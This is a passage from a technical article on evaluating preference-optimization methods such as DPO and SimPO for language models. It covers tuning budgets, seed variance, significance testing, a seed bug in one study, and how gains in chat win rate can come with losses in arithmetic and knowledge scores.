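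At their best settings, the three methods had average scores within 0.05 of each other, with DPO at 1.6. The best SimPO model beat the best DPO model on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. Even this small lead may be partly due to the search, which tried 24 combinations of the two hyperparameters specific to SimPO but only 5 values of the one specific to DPO.

The researchers then compared settings at the 75th percentile, which did better than three quarters of those tried. DPO now won only 44.3% of its comparisons with SimPO. Many DPO runs did not improve on the model they started from, while SimPO and LN-DPO did well over a wider range of settings.

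How easy a method seems to tune depends on the range that researchers search. The five values of $\beta$ that Ahrabian and colleagues tried for DPO ran from 0.01 to 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues found DPO's best values between 0.003 and 0.1, so two of those five would have been too high for any of their set-ups. The two studies used different tasks, and Ahrabian and colleagues say they widened each range until the scores levelled off or became very erratic. Still, two bad values in a grid of five can make a method look hard to tune.

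If SimPO really is easier to tune, that is a good reason to use it, because most people who train a model can't afford dozens of runs. Suppose method A's settings give win rates that average 40% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and method B's average 37% with a standard deviation of 3. The best of two tries is on average 40.6% for A and 38.7% for B. The best of twenty is on average 41.9% for A and 42.6% for B. A is therefore the better choice for a student with two runs, even though B is better for a laboratory with a large budget. A paper that reports only each method's best score from many runs would lead the student to choose B.

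There are also fair rules other than giving each method the same number of tries. SimPO has a margin to tune and DPO doesn't, so twenty runs each would search DPO's settings more finely. Researchers could instead give each method the same computing time, which would favor SimPO because its runs are shorter, or keep searching until neither improves. The winner can depend on which rule they use. Plotting each method's expected best score against the number of tries would let readers compare the methods at whatever number they choose.

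### How far DPO's best settings move

Copying the older method's settings from another paper saves computing time, but Mahadik and colleagues found in a study of DPO alone that it is risky. They trained five sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$.

On the 4B model, the best and worst settings in a grid of 16 were 295 Elo points apart, so the best model should win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's improvement over its starting model was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than it started. With a range this wide, the 3-point standard deviation in the example of two equal methods is not extreme.

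The best learning rate rose between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, then fell as the models got larger. This trend might help with a first guess, but the ranking of settings could change sharply even between neighboring sizes. Settings also didn't transfer reliably from one set of preference data to another.

The results of Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest the same thing. DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.05 for summarization with a 3B model, 0.01 for chat with that model, and 0.003 for chat with the 8B model. The DPO settings that Gupta and colleagues copied use a $\beta$ of 0.01 for all their models. Those models had already had extensive chat training, so a lower value might not have helped, but the only way to know is to try it.

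### What to tune on

Validation loss, the training loss measured on preference pairs that the model hasn't seen, was a bad guide for tuning, although it has the advantage of not needing a judge. Mahadik and colleagues scored each choice on a scale where 0 is the best available setting and 1 the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average score of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, and for the smallest model it meant choosing the worst setting. One problem is that DPO's loss depends on $\beta$, so the losses of runs with different values of $\beta$ aren't directly comparable. But the loss was an unreliable guide even among runs with the same $\beta$.

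Rankings of the settings were much more similar across four chat benchmarks than across seven others, which tested things like science knowledge, math and common sense. For each model size, the researchers ranked the settings by each benchmark and averaged the correlations between the rankings. The averages ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 for the chat benchmarks and from −0.10 to 0.27 for the other seven. The low correlations among the seven are partly expected, since those tests measure different abilities.

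The benchmark used for tuning can greatly change which settings are chosen. On the 4B model, a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$ scored best on the chat benchmarks, while a rate five times higher scored best on the other tests. If a research group tunes its new method for chat but takes its DPO settings from a group that tuned for general ability, DPO will lose on AlpacaEval partly because of that difference in tuning.

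Agreement among chat benchmarks doesn't prove that they are right, because their judges may share biases. Changing the judge made little difference for models of 1.7B and above, where the two judges' rankings of nine settings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar to tell apart. Very small models are therefore poorly suited to finding settings for larger ones. Relying on length-controlled AlpacaEval alone is also risky, since its results conflicted with those of the other chat benchmarks when Mahadik and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

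### The cost of a fair comparison

Equal tuning takes a lot of compute. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days, and Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU-hours, more than five times as much. Spangher and colleagues (2025) used about 3,500 training runs to compare 17 algorithms. Few researchers who propose a new method can tune every older method this way, and those who can have little incentive, because a better-tuned competitor makes their own gain smaller.

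Stopping poor runs early would reduce the compute needed for these comparisons. Mahadik and colleagues found that 20% to 30% of a DPO run is often enough for a useful ranking of settings. A researcher could start 20 runs, stop them all a quarter of the way through, and finish only the best four. That would take as much compute as 8 full runs instead of 20. It is unknown whether early results are as informative for SimPO and other methods. If they aren't, the shortcut would favor DPO.

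Researchers who can't do even that could give the older method as many tuning runs as the new one, on the same model and data, and publish every score. With seven runs of each method, readers would see whether the new method's typical run is better or only its best one. They would also see whether the older method's best setting was at the edge of its search range, in which case a wider search might have closed the gap.

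## Twenty DPO variants and four model sizes: does the ranking hold?

Even when methods are tuned equally, their results depend partly on luck in the training run, and most studies that tune carefully have enough compute for only one run per setting. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained DPO and 19 of its variants with five seeds each. Including comparisons at other model sizes, the study took about 240 runs, all using the OXRL code base and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters. It is a preprint by a single author, and some of its headline findings don't hold up when examined closely.

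The study's main score is accuracy on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and it doesn't measure chat win rates. The results are still relevant to claims from AlpacaEval, because SimPO, AlphaPO, IPO, ORPO and many of the other methods tested have also been evaluated there, and their inventors present them as better ways to train models in general. Each GSM8K problem also has one right answer, so scoring doesn't need an LLM judge, which could add bias.

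### Five runs of the same method

At 1.5B, DPO averaged 49.76% accuracy over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points. The data, hyperparameters and test problems were the same for every seed. Decoding was greedy, so none of the variation came from randomly sampling tokens.

A test over prompts misses most of this variation. Suppose two of these DPO models disagree on 20% of the problems, with one right and the other wrong. A paired test then gives their difference a standard error of 1.2 points, so any gap above 2.4 points is significant. But if each run's score has a standard deviation of 2.27 points, the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of 3.2 points and will exceed 2.4 points about 45% of the time. The test would correctly find a difference between the two models, even though both were trained with the same method.

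### Welch's t-test

To compare methods, we have to treat each training run as one data point. Welch's t-test does this without assuming that both methods vary equally from run to run. For methods $A$ and $B$ with averages $\bar{x}$, standard deviations $s$ and numbers of runs $n$, it calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

ORPO had the highest average of the 20, at 53.89%, with a standard deviation of 0.60. It beat DPO by 4.12 points (before rounding the averages), with a standard error of 1.05 and a $t$ of 3.9.

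If this were a z-score, the p-value would be about 0.0001. But five runs give only a rough idea of how much a method varies. For DPO, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.4 to 6.5 points. If the five runs happened to land close together, $t$ comes out too large. The test therefore compares $t$ with a curve that has fatter tails than the bell curve. How fat they are depends on a number called the degrees of freedom:

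$$\nu = \frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1} + \dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

For ORPO and DPO, $\nu$ is only 4.6, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from DPO's five runs. The p-value is then 0.013, more than a hundred times the value the normal distribution gives.

### Nineteen tests and the Bonferroni correction

A p-value of 0.013 would normally count as significant, but Li ran 19 such tests, one for each variant against DPO. If all the variants were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%.

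The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/19, or 0.0026. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the tests aren't independent. These 19 aren't, because they all use the same five DPO runs. If those runs scored low by chance, every variant looks better than it should.

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Lead over DPO | p-value |
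|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | 4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | 3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | 2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| β-DPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

After correction, neither ORPO nor any other variant that scored above DPO is significantly better than it. The only significant difference is for SimPO, which scores 11.5 points below DPO. The result is the same under the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of findings that are false instead of the chance of having any false findings.

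Tables of AlpacaEval scores raise the same problem. A paper that compares its method with eight older ones on four models and three benchmarks makes 96 comparisons, and some of them will look significant by chance.

### No significant winner, but real differences

The tests were unlikely to detect a gain of ordinary size, so they can't support Li's conclusion that changes to the loss function bring negligible gains. Li claims that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point. With DPO's standard deviation in both groups, a single test at 0.05 reaches 80% power only for a true difference of about 4.6 points, and a test at the corrected threshold needs about 7.8. A method 3 points better than DPO would pass the corrected test less than 10% of the time. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 20 seeds per method.

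KTO leads DPO by 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to 3.9, so it could be worse than DPO or better by more than most AlpacaEval papers claim for their methods. The interval for ORPO's lead over DPO is 1.3 to 6.9 points before correcting for the number of tests. ORPO may well be better than DPO at this task, but the evidence isn't strong enough to pick it out of 19 candidates after seeing the scores.

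SimPO and AlphaPO are far below the rest, but the other 18 methods also differ by more than chance would likely produce. The standard deviation of their five-seed averages is 2.4 points, and it should be about 1.1 if the methods were equally good. An analysis of variance, the usual test for whether several groups share the same average, gives a p-value below 0.0001. This result applies to the settings that Li used, and the data can't establish which of the methods beat DPO.

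Li's figure of about 1 point for the effect of the loss function is also too low, judging by the paper's later results. In a repeat at 1.5B, the best and worst of DPO, IPO and KTO differ by 3.2 points. At 7B, the gap between the best and worst of four preference methods is 5.6 points.

### A bug that removed the seed

The repeat was necessary because many of the original seeds had no effect. The component of PyTorch, the software library behind the training code, that sets the order of the training examples uses its own seed. That seed is 0 unless the programmer changes it, and Li's code never passed the new seed to it. In the comparison across model sizes, the three runs of DPO at 1.5B were therefore identical despite their different seeds, and each scored exactly 51.18%.

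Li found the bug afterwards, fixed it and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.1%, and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. The single data order used in every earlier run had therefore raised SimPO's score by almost 5 points. A researcher might mistake three identical scores for proof that a method is very stable, and Li warns that other studies probably have the same bug.

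The bug's effect on the 20 variants is less clear. According to an appendix, 12 of them ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, yet the results table gives every variant a standard deviation above zero. Identical models that always choose their most probable token should have identical accuracy. The averages look sound, however. For DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, they are within 0.7 points of the averages from the smaller repeat with working seeds. The standard deviations are less trustworthy, and all the p-values depend on them.

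### SimPO with the wrong β

SimPO's large deficit probably comes from its settings. Li writes that the variants used their published default settings, but the paper lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a margin $\gamma$ of 0.5 for SimPO, while Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. The listed values are for the comparison across model sizes, but SimPO scored almost the same in both experiments at 1.5B, so it probably had the same settings in both.

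A $\beta$ of 0.1 is reasonable for DPO, but SimPO's averages per token are much smaller numbers than DPO's sums and need a larger $\beta$. If the better answer's average log probability is ahead by $m$, SimPO's training pushes on that pair with a weight proportional to

$$\sigma(\gamma - \beta m)$$

With the values that Meng and colleagues used for Llama 3 8B Instruct, 2.5 and 1.4, the weight is 0.80 for a tied pair and 0.25 once the better answer leads by 1. With Li's values, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, so training gives pairs that the model already ranks correctly almost as much weight as pairs it gets wrong. SimPO also has no frozen copy to limit how far the model moves. This could explain why SimPO's accuracy was so low, but only a run with the right $\beta$ would settle it.

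The significance test can't detect a mistake like this. It correctly shows that SimPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 is worse than DPO on this task, and more seeds would only make that result more certain.

### From last place to first

The study's best-known result is that the ranking reverses as models get larger. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent, and its last column uses a second scoring rule.

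| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO ranks last at 1.5B and first at 7B, while supervised fine-tuning drops from first to last. Li calls this a complete inversion of the ranking and recommends SimPO for models of 7B and above.

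The 3B scores are strange, since a 3B model should not do worse than a model half its size. The cause is the format of the answers. The standard, strict scoring rule accepts a number only after four hash signs, while the flexible rule takes the last number anywhere in the answer. Before any training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one, so it usually solved the problem but wrote the result in the wrong form. Every training method that Li scored under both rules lowered the flexible score, to between 41% and 44%. The 3B column therefore mostly measures whether the models learned to write the hash signs.

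At 7B, SimPO comes first under the strict rule but falls below DPO, IPO and KTO under the flexible one. Unusually good formatting, which is Li's explanation for SimPO's higher strict score, can't be the only cause, because a correct number after the marker would normally be the last number too. SimPO's model probably kept writing after its answer and mentioned other numbers. If so, the flexible rule understates SimPO's accuracy, and SimPO and DPO are about equally good at arithmetic. SimPO's strict lead over DPO is 2.0 points, with an unpaired z-score of only 1.4 over the 1,319 problems. Li ran two seeds for each of these methods, but before fixing the bug, so each effectively has one run.

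SimPO does narrow the gap with DPO, though, from 10 points at 1.5B to at most 4 points at 7B. That change is too large for seeds or scoring to explain.

Model size may not be the cause. At 7B, Li trained with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, whereas the smaller models in the table had all their weights trained. To rule out LoRA as the cause, Li also used it at 3B and found nearly the same scores as with full training. This is weak evidence, though, because the 3B scores depend heavily on format. SimPO also got the same 3B score, 6.90%, with both methods, which would be an odd coincidence.

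Supervised fine-tuning falls in the ranking from 1.5B to 7B under both scoring rules. It leads DPO by 5.3 points at 1.5B and trails it by 4.7 to 7.4 points at 7B. However, the preference methods trained on the model's own attempts at the problems, while supervised fine-tuning used the reference solutions that come with GSM8K. A small model may have much to learn from those solutions, while a 7B model may already write better ones. The comparison can't separate this effect of the data from the effect of the loss function.

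Fixed settings are another possible reason for the change of order. Li used the same learning rate for every size, although DPO's best settings change with size. When Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine DPO settings on chat benchmarks, the rankings for the 0.6B and 1.7B models agreed, with a correlation of 0.70, and so did those for 4B, 8B and 14B, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.82. But all six correlations between a small and a large model were negative. On all the benchmarks combined, the best setting at 1.7B was the worst of the nine at 4B. With one seed per setting, chance probably contributed, but it is hard to attribute all six negative correlations to chance alone. If the ranking of DPO's own settings changes with size, a ranking of methods run at fixed settings can change too, even if the methods are equally good.

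### A spread of 19 points on one task and half a point on others

Li also tested the 1.5B models on tasks they had not been trained for. On GSM8K, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points, from 38.7% for SimPO to 58.0% for SGRPO. (SGRPO is a form of online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and is rewarded for correct ones.) On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, the same five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other. On three tests of science questions and common sense, the average scores of six trained models spanned 0.47 points.

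Li notes that on MATH, SimPO moves up from last to second. But each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points over the problems, which is larger than the gap between first and last place, so the scores are too noisy to rank the variants.

The untrained model averaged 59.3% on the three general tests, and the trained models all scored between 59.0% and 59.5%. Gains of 7 to 27 points on one benchmark can therefore come with almost no change on others, and the size of a gain doesn't indicate whether it will transfer. Training on school arithmetic barely changed general abilities, so it couldn't reveal how the methods differ in their effect on them. The choice of method may still matter for broader training, such as on UltraFeedback.

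### Seeds in chat win rates

Few papers that report chat win rates repeat their training runs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses three seeds per experiment. It compares random and active selection of preference pairs in online DPO, which keeps making new pairs from the current model's answers. Active selection looks for prompts on which the model is uncertain and for pairs whose two answers it already rates very differently. The table gives win rates in percent for Qwen 2.5 7B against the same model before DPO, with the standard deviation over seeds in parentheses.

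| Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 (0.1) | 49.0 (0.9) |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.1 (2.7) | 51.6 (1.4) |
| GPT-5 nano | 53.4 (1.3) | 49.1 (1.5) |

Random choice wins with all three judges by 4 to 7 points, well above the variation between runs. It is also about twenty times faster per round of training.

Each standard deviation comes from only three runs, so the value of 0.1 is probably due to chance. Pooling the six gives a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If runs vary as much on AlpacaEval 2, the gap between two methods with one run each has a standard deviation of 2.1 points from the runs alone. Combining this with the paired error of 1.4 points over prompts gives a total of about 2.5, so a gap would have to reach 5 points to be significant. This threshold is somewhat too strict, because the paired error already includes the part of the variation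 between runs that comes from how each model happens to answer particular prompts.

By this standard, SimPO's raw leads over DPO of 8.3 and 9.9 points on Mistral 7B are still significant. Its length-controlled lead of 4.4 points on Llama 3 8B Instruct is not, though it is significant in a test over prompts. A gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs is weak evidence about a method, even if the researchers chose the prompts, judge and hyperparameters fairly.

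Three runs per method would lower the total error to about 1.9 points. Li's 7B runs each took around six hours on one H100, so five seeds for each of two methods would cost about $180 at the paper's price of $3 an hour. Full training on a larger data set costs much more.

Averages can also hide runs that fail. When Oh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to be harmless, with random pairs and a weak reward model as judge, the win rate averaged 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Two runs at 96% and one at 29% would give these figures. With active selection, the average was 96.5% and the standard deviation was 0.3 points. A researcher who ran each method once could easily have seen no difference between them, or a difference of more than 60 points.

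The judge affected the comparison too. On harmlessness with Qwen3 1.7B, random pairs led by 18.7 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge but trailed by 0.6 points with Skywork, a strong open reward model. The judge both labeled the training pairs and scored the results, so these experiments don't show which role caused the difference.

### Other sizes and other models

Rankings by chat win rate also change with model size. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) introduced MMPO, which had consistently higher win rates than its rivals on AlpacaEval's prompts for three models with 135 million to 1 billion parameters. On Llama 3 8B, however, MMPO's best win rate against the starting model was 63.4%, and DPO's was 64.5%.

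*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) compared methods that learn from numerical ratings as well as from which answer is better. RPO and RIPO did best on a model with 135 million parameters. At 360 million they were about level with a third method, RDPO, and at 1.7 billion RDPO was clearly ahead. The researchers had to retune the older methods for these models, because the best settings could be very different from those for 7B and 8B models. Size can still affect the ranking after careful tuning, since pairwise losses clearly led pointwise ones only on the larger of the two Llama models that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned for chat.

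Even two models of the same size can give different rankings. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) applied six methods to two 3B models and graded the answers in MT-Bench's eight categories. SimPO came last on SmolLM (4.59) and first on Llama 3.2 (6.62). With so few questions, most of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but ORPO's gap on Llama is too large for that. ORPO scored 4.70 on SmolLM, level with DPO, but 2.12 on Llama, where the untrained model scored 6.33. In Li's experiment with Qwen 1.5B, ORPO had the highest average of all 20 methods.

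The results of Meng and colleagues are more reassuring for 7B and 8B models. SimPO has the highest length-controlled win rate in all four set-ups, and DPO and R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty) take the next two places. The order below them is much less stable. IPO is fourth in both Llama 3 set-ups, sixth on Mistral 7B Base and last on Mistral 7B Instruct. It beats KTO by 2.5 points on Llama 3 8B Instruct but trails it by 4.2 on Mistral 7B Instruct.

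## Chat win rates against tests of arithmetic, knowledge and safety

After Meng and colleagues released their SimPO versions of Llama 3, users told them that the models had become worse at other tasks, such as GSM8K's arithmetic problems and MMLU's knowledge questions. A lead in win rate can persist across new prompts and seeds while the model gets worse at tasks with a right answer.

In September 2024 they published a follow-up. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the model. They also trained Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google, with SimPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on the two tests, all in percent.

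| Model | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, as released by Meta | – | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| with SimPO | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| with SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| with SimPO, published version | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, as released by Google | – | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| with DPO | – | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
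| with SimPO | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| with SimPO, published version | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| with SimPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

The published Llama 3 model has the highest win rate in its group, but its accuracy on arithmetic problems is 21 percentage points lower than that of the model it started from. If the test used all 1,319 GSM8K problems, that drop is about 12 standard errors.

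At the middle learning rate, the win rate rose by 18.6 points, about two thirds of the eventual 27.7-point gain, while GSM8K fell by 1.5 points, which could be chance, and MMLU rose slightly. Doubling the learning rate added 9.1 points to the win rate but lowered GSM8K by 19.6 points and MMLU by 7.4. A researcher who tuned on AlpacaEval alone would choose the damaging setting for Llama 3 and a harmless one for Gemma 2, and could not tell from the win rates which was which.

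This also affects the comparison with DPO. DPO reached 48.2% on Llama 3 with the same kind of training data, so SimPO's published lead is 5.5 points. The SimPO model that kept its arithmetic ability scores 44.6%, 3.6 points below DPO. But the DPO model had also lost much of its arithmetic ability, so this doesn't show that DPO is the better method. Comparing the methods on models that keep this ability would require running DPO at several learning rates too.

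### Arithmetic losses across methods and test formats

Other methods besides SimPO also show this loss. Meng and colleagues had earlier tested all their models on GSM8K with five solved examples in the prompt (five-shot). These are some of the results.

| Method | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
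| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| RRHF | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |

DPO lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's score as much as SimPO did, so SimPO's lack of a frozen copy can't be the main cause there. Meng and colleagues describe ORPO as the exception to these drops and credit the supervised term in its loss function, which directly rewards giving the better answer a high probability. But ORPO also lost 3.6 and 4.1 points in the two Instruct set-ups. RRHF has such a term too, and Mistral 7B Base fell from 28.1% to 4.8% with it.

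An average over several tests can hide a large drop on one of them. On Llama 3 8B Base, SimPO raised the average of six tests from 62.3% to 63.4%, even though the score on GSM8K, one of the six, fell by 14.8 points. Scores rose by 14.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and by 5.0 points on a set of science questions. Someone who saw only the average could conclude that SimPO improves general ability.

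The size of a loss also depends on whether the prompt includes solved examples. The published Llama 3 model lost 6.8 points on MMLU with no examples (zero-shot, as in the first table), but only 0.6 points with five, from 67.1% to 66.5%. The model had probably kept most of its knowledge but become worse at using it, or at giving the answer in the required form, without examples. That still matters to users, who rarely supply five solved examples. GSM8K scores fell by 13.0 points with examples and 21.1 without, so formatting is less likely to explain the arithmetic loss.

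### How training can make a right answer less likely

Meng and colleagues suggest several causes for the arithmetic losses, including the training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch of chat templates. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's. When Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed only the template for a version of Llama 3 8B in *Style Outweighs Substance*, its math score fell from 16.4% to 7.2%. A template problem alone can't easily explain why Llama 3 scored 77.0% on GSM8K after training at one learning rate and 57.4% at double that rate.

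Another explanation is that SimPO's loss can fall even when the better answer becomes less likely, because it depends only on the gap between the two answers' average log probabilities. Suppose these are −0.5 for the better answer and −0.7 for the worse one, and training moves them to −0.9 and −1.6. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.7, so the loss falls. But the typical probability of a token in the better answer has dropped from 0.61 to 0.41, and the model now writes something else more often. DPO's loss can also fall while the better answer becomes less likely.

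Arithmetic may suffer more than conversation because one token can make a correct solution wrong. Suppose two solutions are identical except that one contains "2 + 2 = 4" and the other "2 + 2 = 5". Training pushes the probability of the later steps up in the first solution and down in the second. These updates oppose each other because the two contexts are nearly the same. If the downward push is stronger, the model becomes less likely to write correct steps.

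Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, argue that the downward push on the worse answer does tend to outweigh the upward push on the better one. In both DPO and SimPO, the push on an answer is the gradient of its probability divided by that probability. They conclude that the push on the worse answer becomes infinite as its probability approaches zero. This seems to be a mistake, because the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability, which keeps the ratio finite. For a single token with probability $p$, the push on the score from which the model computes that probability has size $1 - p$. A token in the worse answer with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a push of 0.99, and a token in the better answer with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1. The downward push in this example is about ten times as strong, so a milder form of the argument still works.

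Their remedy is to train on the probabilities instead of their logarithms:

$$L_{\text{SimPER}} = -\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right) + \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)$$

In the loss used by Xiao and colleagues, each term is the typical probability of a token in an answer. The push on an answer is proportional to that probability, so an answer at 0.05 gets a tenth of the weight of one at 0.5, and training largely stops pushing down answers that are already unlikely. They report gains of up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 over older methods and the best average rank across ten tests of other abilities. If this holds up, a model can improve at chat without losing other skills, though a method can rank well against its competitors and still leave the model worse at those tests than it was before training.

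Meng and colleagues added a supervised term to SimPO on Llama 3. This raised the five-shot GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering nearly two thirds of what the model had lost, but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. Using the middle learning rate was a better trade-off. It avoided 93% of the GSM8K loss in the zero-shot format and lowered the win rate by 9.1 points instead of 12.3.

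None of this explains why Gemma 2 avoided the decline seen in Llama 3. Meng and colleagues suspect a difference in the underlying models but don't go further. Both models were trained on their own answers to the same prompts, ranked by the same reward model, so the source of the data is an unlikely cause. The same learning rate may change Gemma less than Llama 3. At the highest learning rate they report for Gemma, its win rate and both test scores are slightly lower than at the middle one. That could be chance or the start of the same decline, and distinguishing the two would require a run at a higher learning rate.

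### The checkpoint with the best win rate and the one with the best accuracy

Researchers also choose when to stop training, and the choice can favor chat or other skills. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, which introduced MMPO, compares the two choices. For each method and model, the researchers trained for five passes through the data at three values of $\beta$, then picked the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the one with the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval's prompts. The win rates are against the model before preference training, so 50% means no change, and they are averaged over two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each cell lists the most accurate checkpoint first and the one with the highest win rate second.

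| Model | DPO, win rate | DPO, accuracy | MMPO, win rate | MMPO, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 6.2 → 16.3 | 33.1 → 32.8 | 61.9 → 68.1 | 34.4 → 34.1 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 57.1 → 71.8 | 36.6 → 35.0 | 66.5 → 67.5 | 36.6 → 36.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.6 → 51.5 | 47.7 → 43.7 | 64.0 → 67.3 | 46.7 → 43.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.0 → 64.5 | 59.2 → 57.4 | 57.1 → 63.4 | 56.4 → 54.8 |

In every row, the checkpoint with the best win rate is less accurate than the most accurate checkpoint and has a higher win rate. Choosing by these two measures was bound to produce that pattern, so only the sizes of the differences are informative, and they vary a lot. For DPO on Llama 3 8B, choosing by win rate gained half a point of win rate, less than the usual chance error, and lost 1.8 points of accuracy. On the 1B model it gained 4.9 points and lost 3.9. On the 360M model it gained 14.7 and lost 1.6,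 which many developers would accept.

Multiple-choice tests may also understate the loss of ability, because they don't require a model to write out a correct solution step by step, a skill at which the published Llama 3 SimPO model had become worse.

The MMPO researchers also say they couldn't reproduce SimPO's lead and that DPO beat it in all their experiments. Their own figures contradict this for the smallest model, where SimPO peaked at about 37% and DPO at 16.3%. They trained SimPO with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.5. These values are far below the recommended ones, as Li's were in the comparison of twenty variants, so the result is weak evidence against SimPO.

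### No transfer and loss of a skill

SimPO raised Gemma 2's win rate by 21 points, but the gain did not transfer to tests of arithmetic or knowledge. GSM8K rose by 0.6 and MMLU fell by 0.5. Training on preferences between chat answers should not be expected to teach arithmetic. These flat scores are compatible with the claim that the judge prefers the new model's answers in conversation, but they rule out the broader claim that the model has become better in general.

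Llama 3's result is more serious because training made the model worse at something it could already do. Someone who only wants help wording a letter may still prefer the trained model, but someone who also asks it to split a restaurant bill may not. A paper that reports only the win rate omits such losses, which may differ greatly between two methods with the same win rate.

Showing that a model has lost a skill and showing that it has kept it require different tests. A loss shows up in a paired comparison between the trained model and the model it started from, but a comparison with a rival method can miss it if both have lost the skill. A nonsignificant drop does not show that the skill is intact. If the old and new models disagree on 20% of GSM8K's problems, as in the earlier example of two DPO runs, only a drop of more than 2.4 points is significant, so a real loss of 2 points could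 easily go undetected. To test whether the skill is intact, researchers can decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then check that the 95% interval for the change excludes a loss of that size. For Gemma 2 with SimPO, the unpaired interval on GSM8K runs from about −1.9 to 3.1 points, which rules out a loss of more than 2 points. This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of problems, but not for variation between training runs.

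### SOS-Bench and eight leading models

Feuer and colleagues make the broader claim that LLM judges' preferences "do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge, and instruction following". To measure these, they combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 questions with known answers.

| Group | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro, competition math, coding, logic puzzles |
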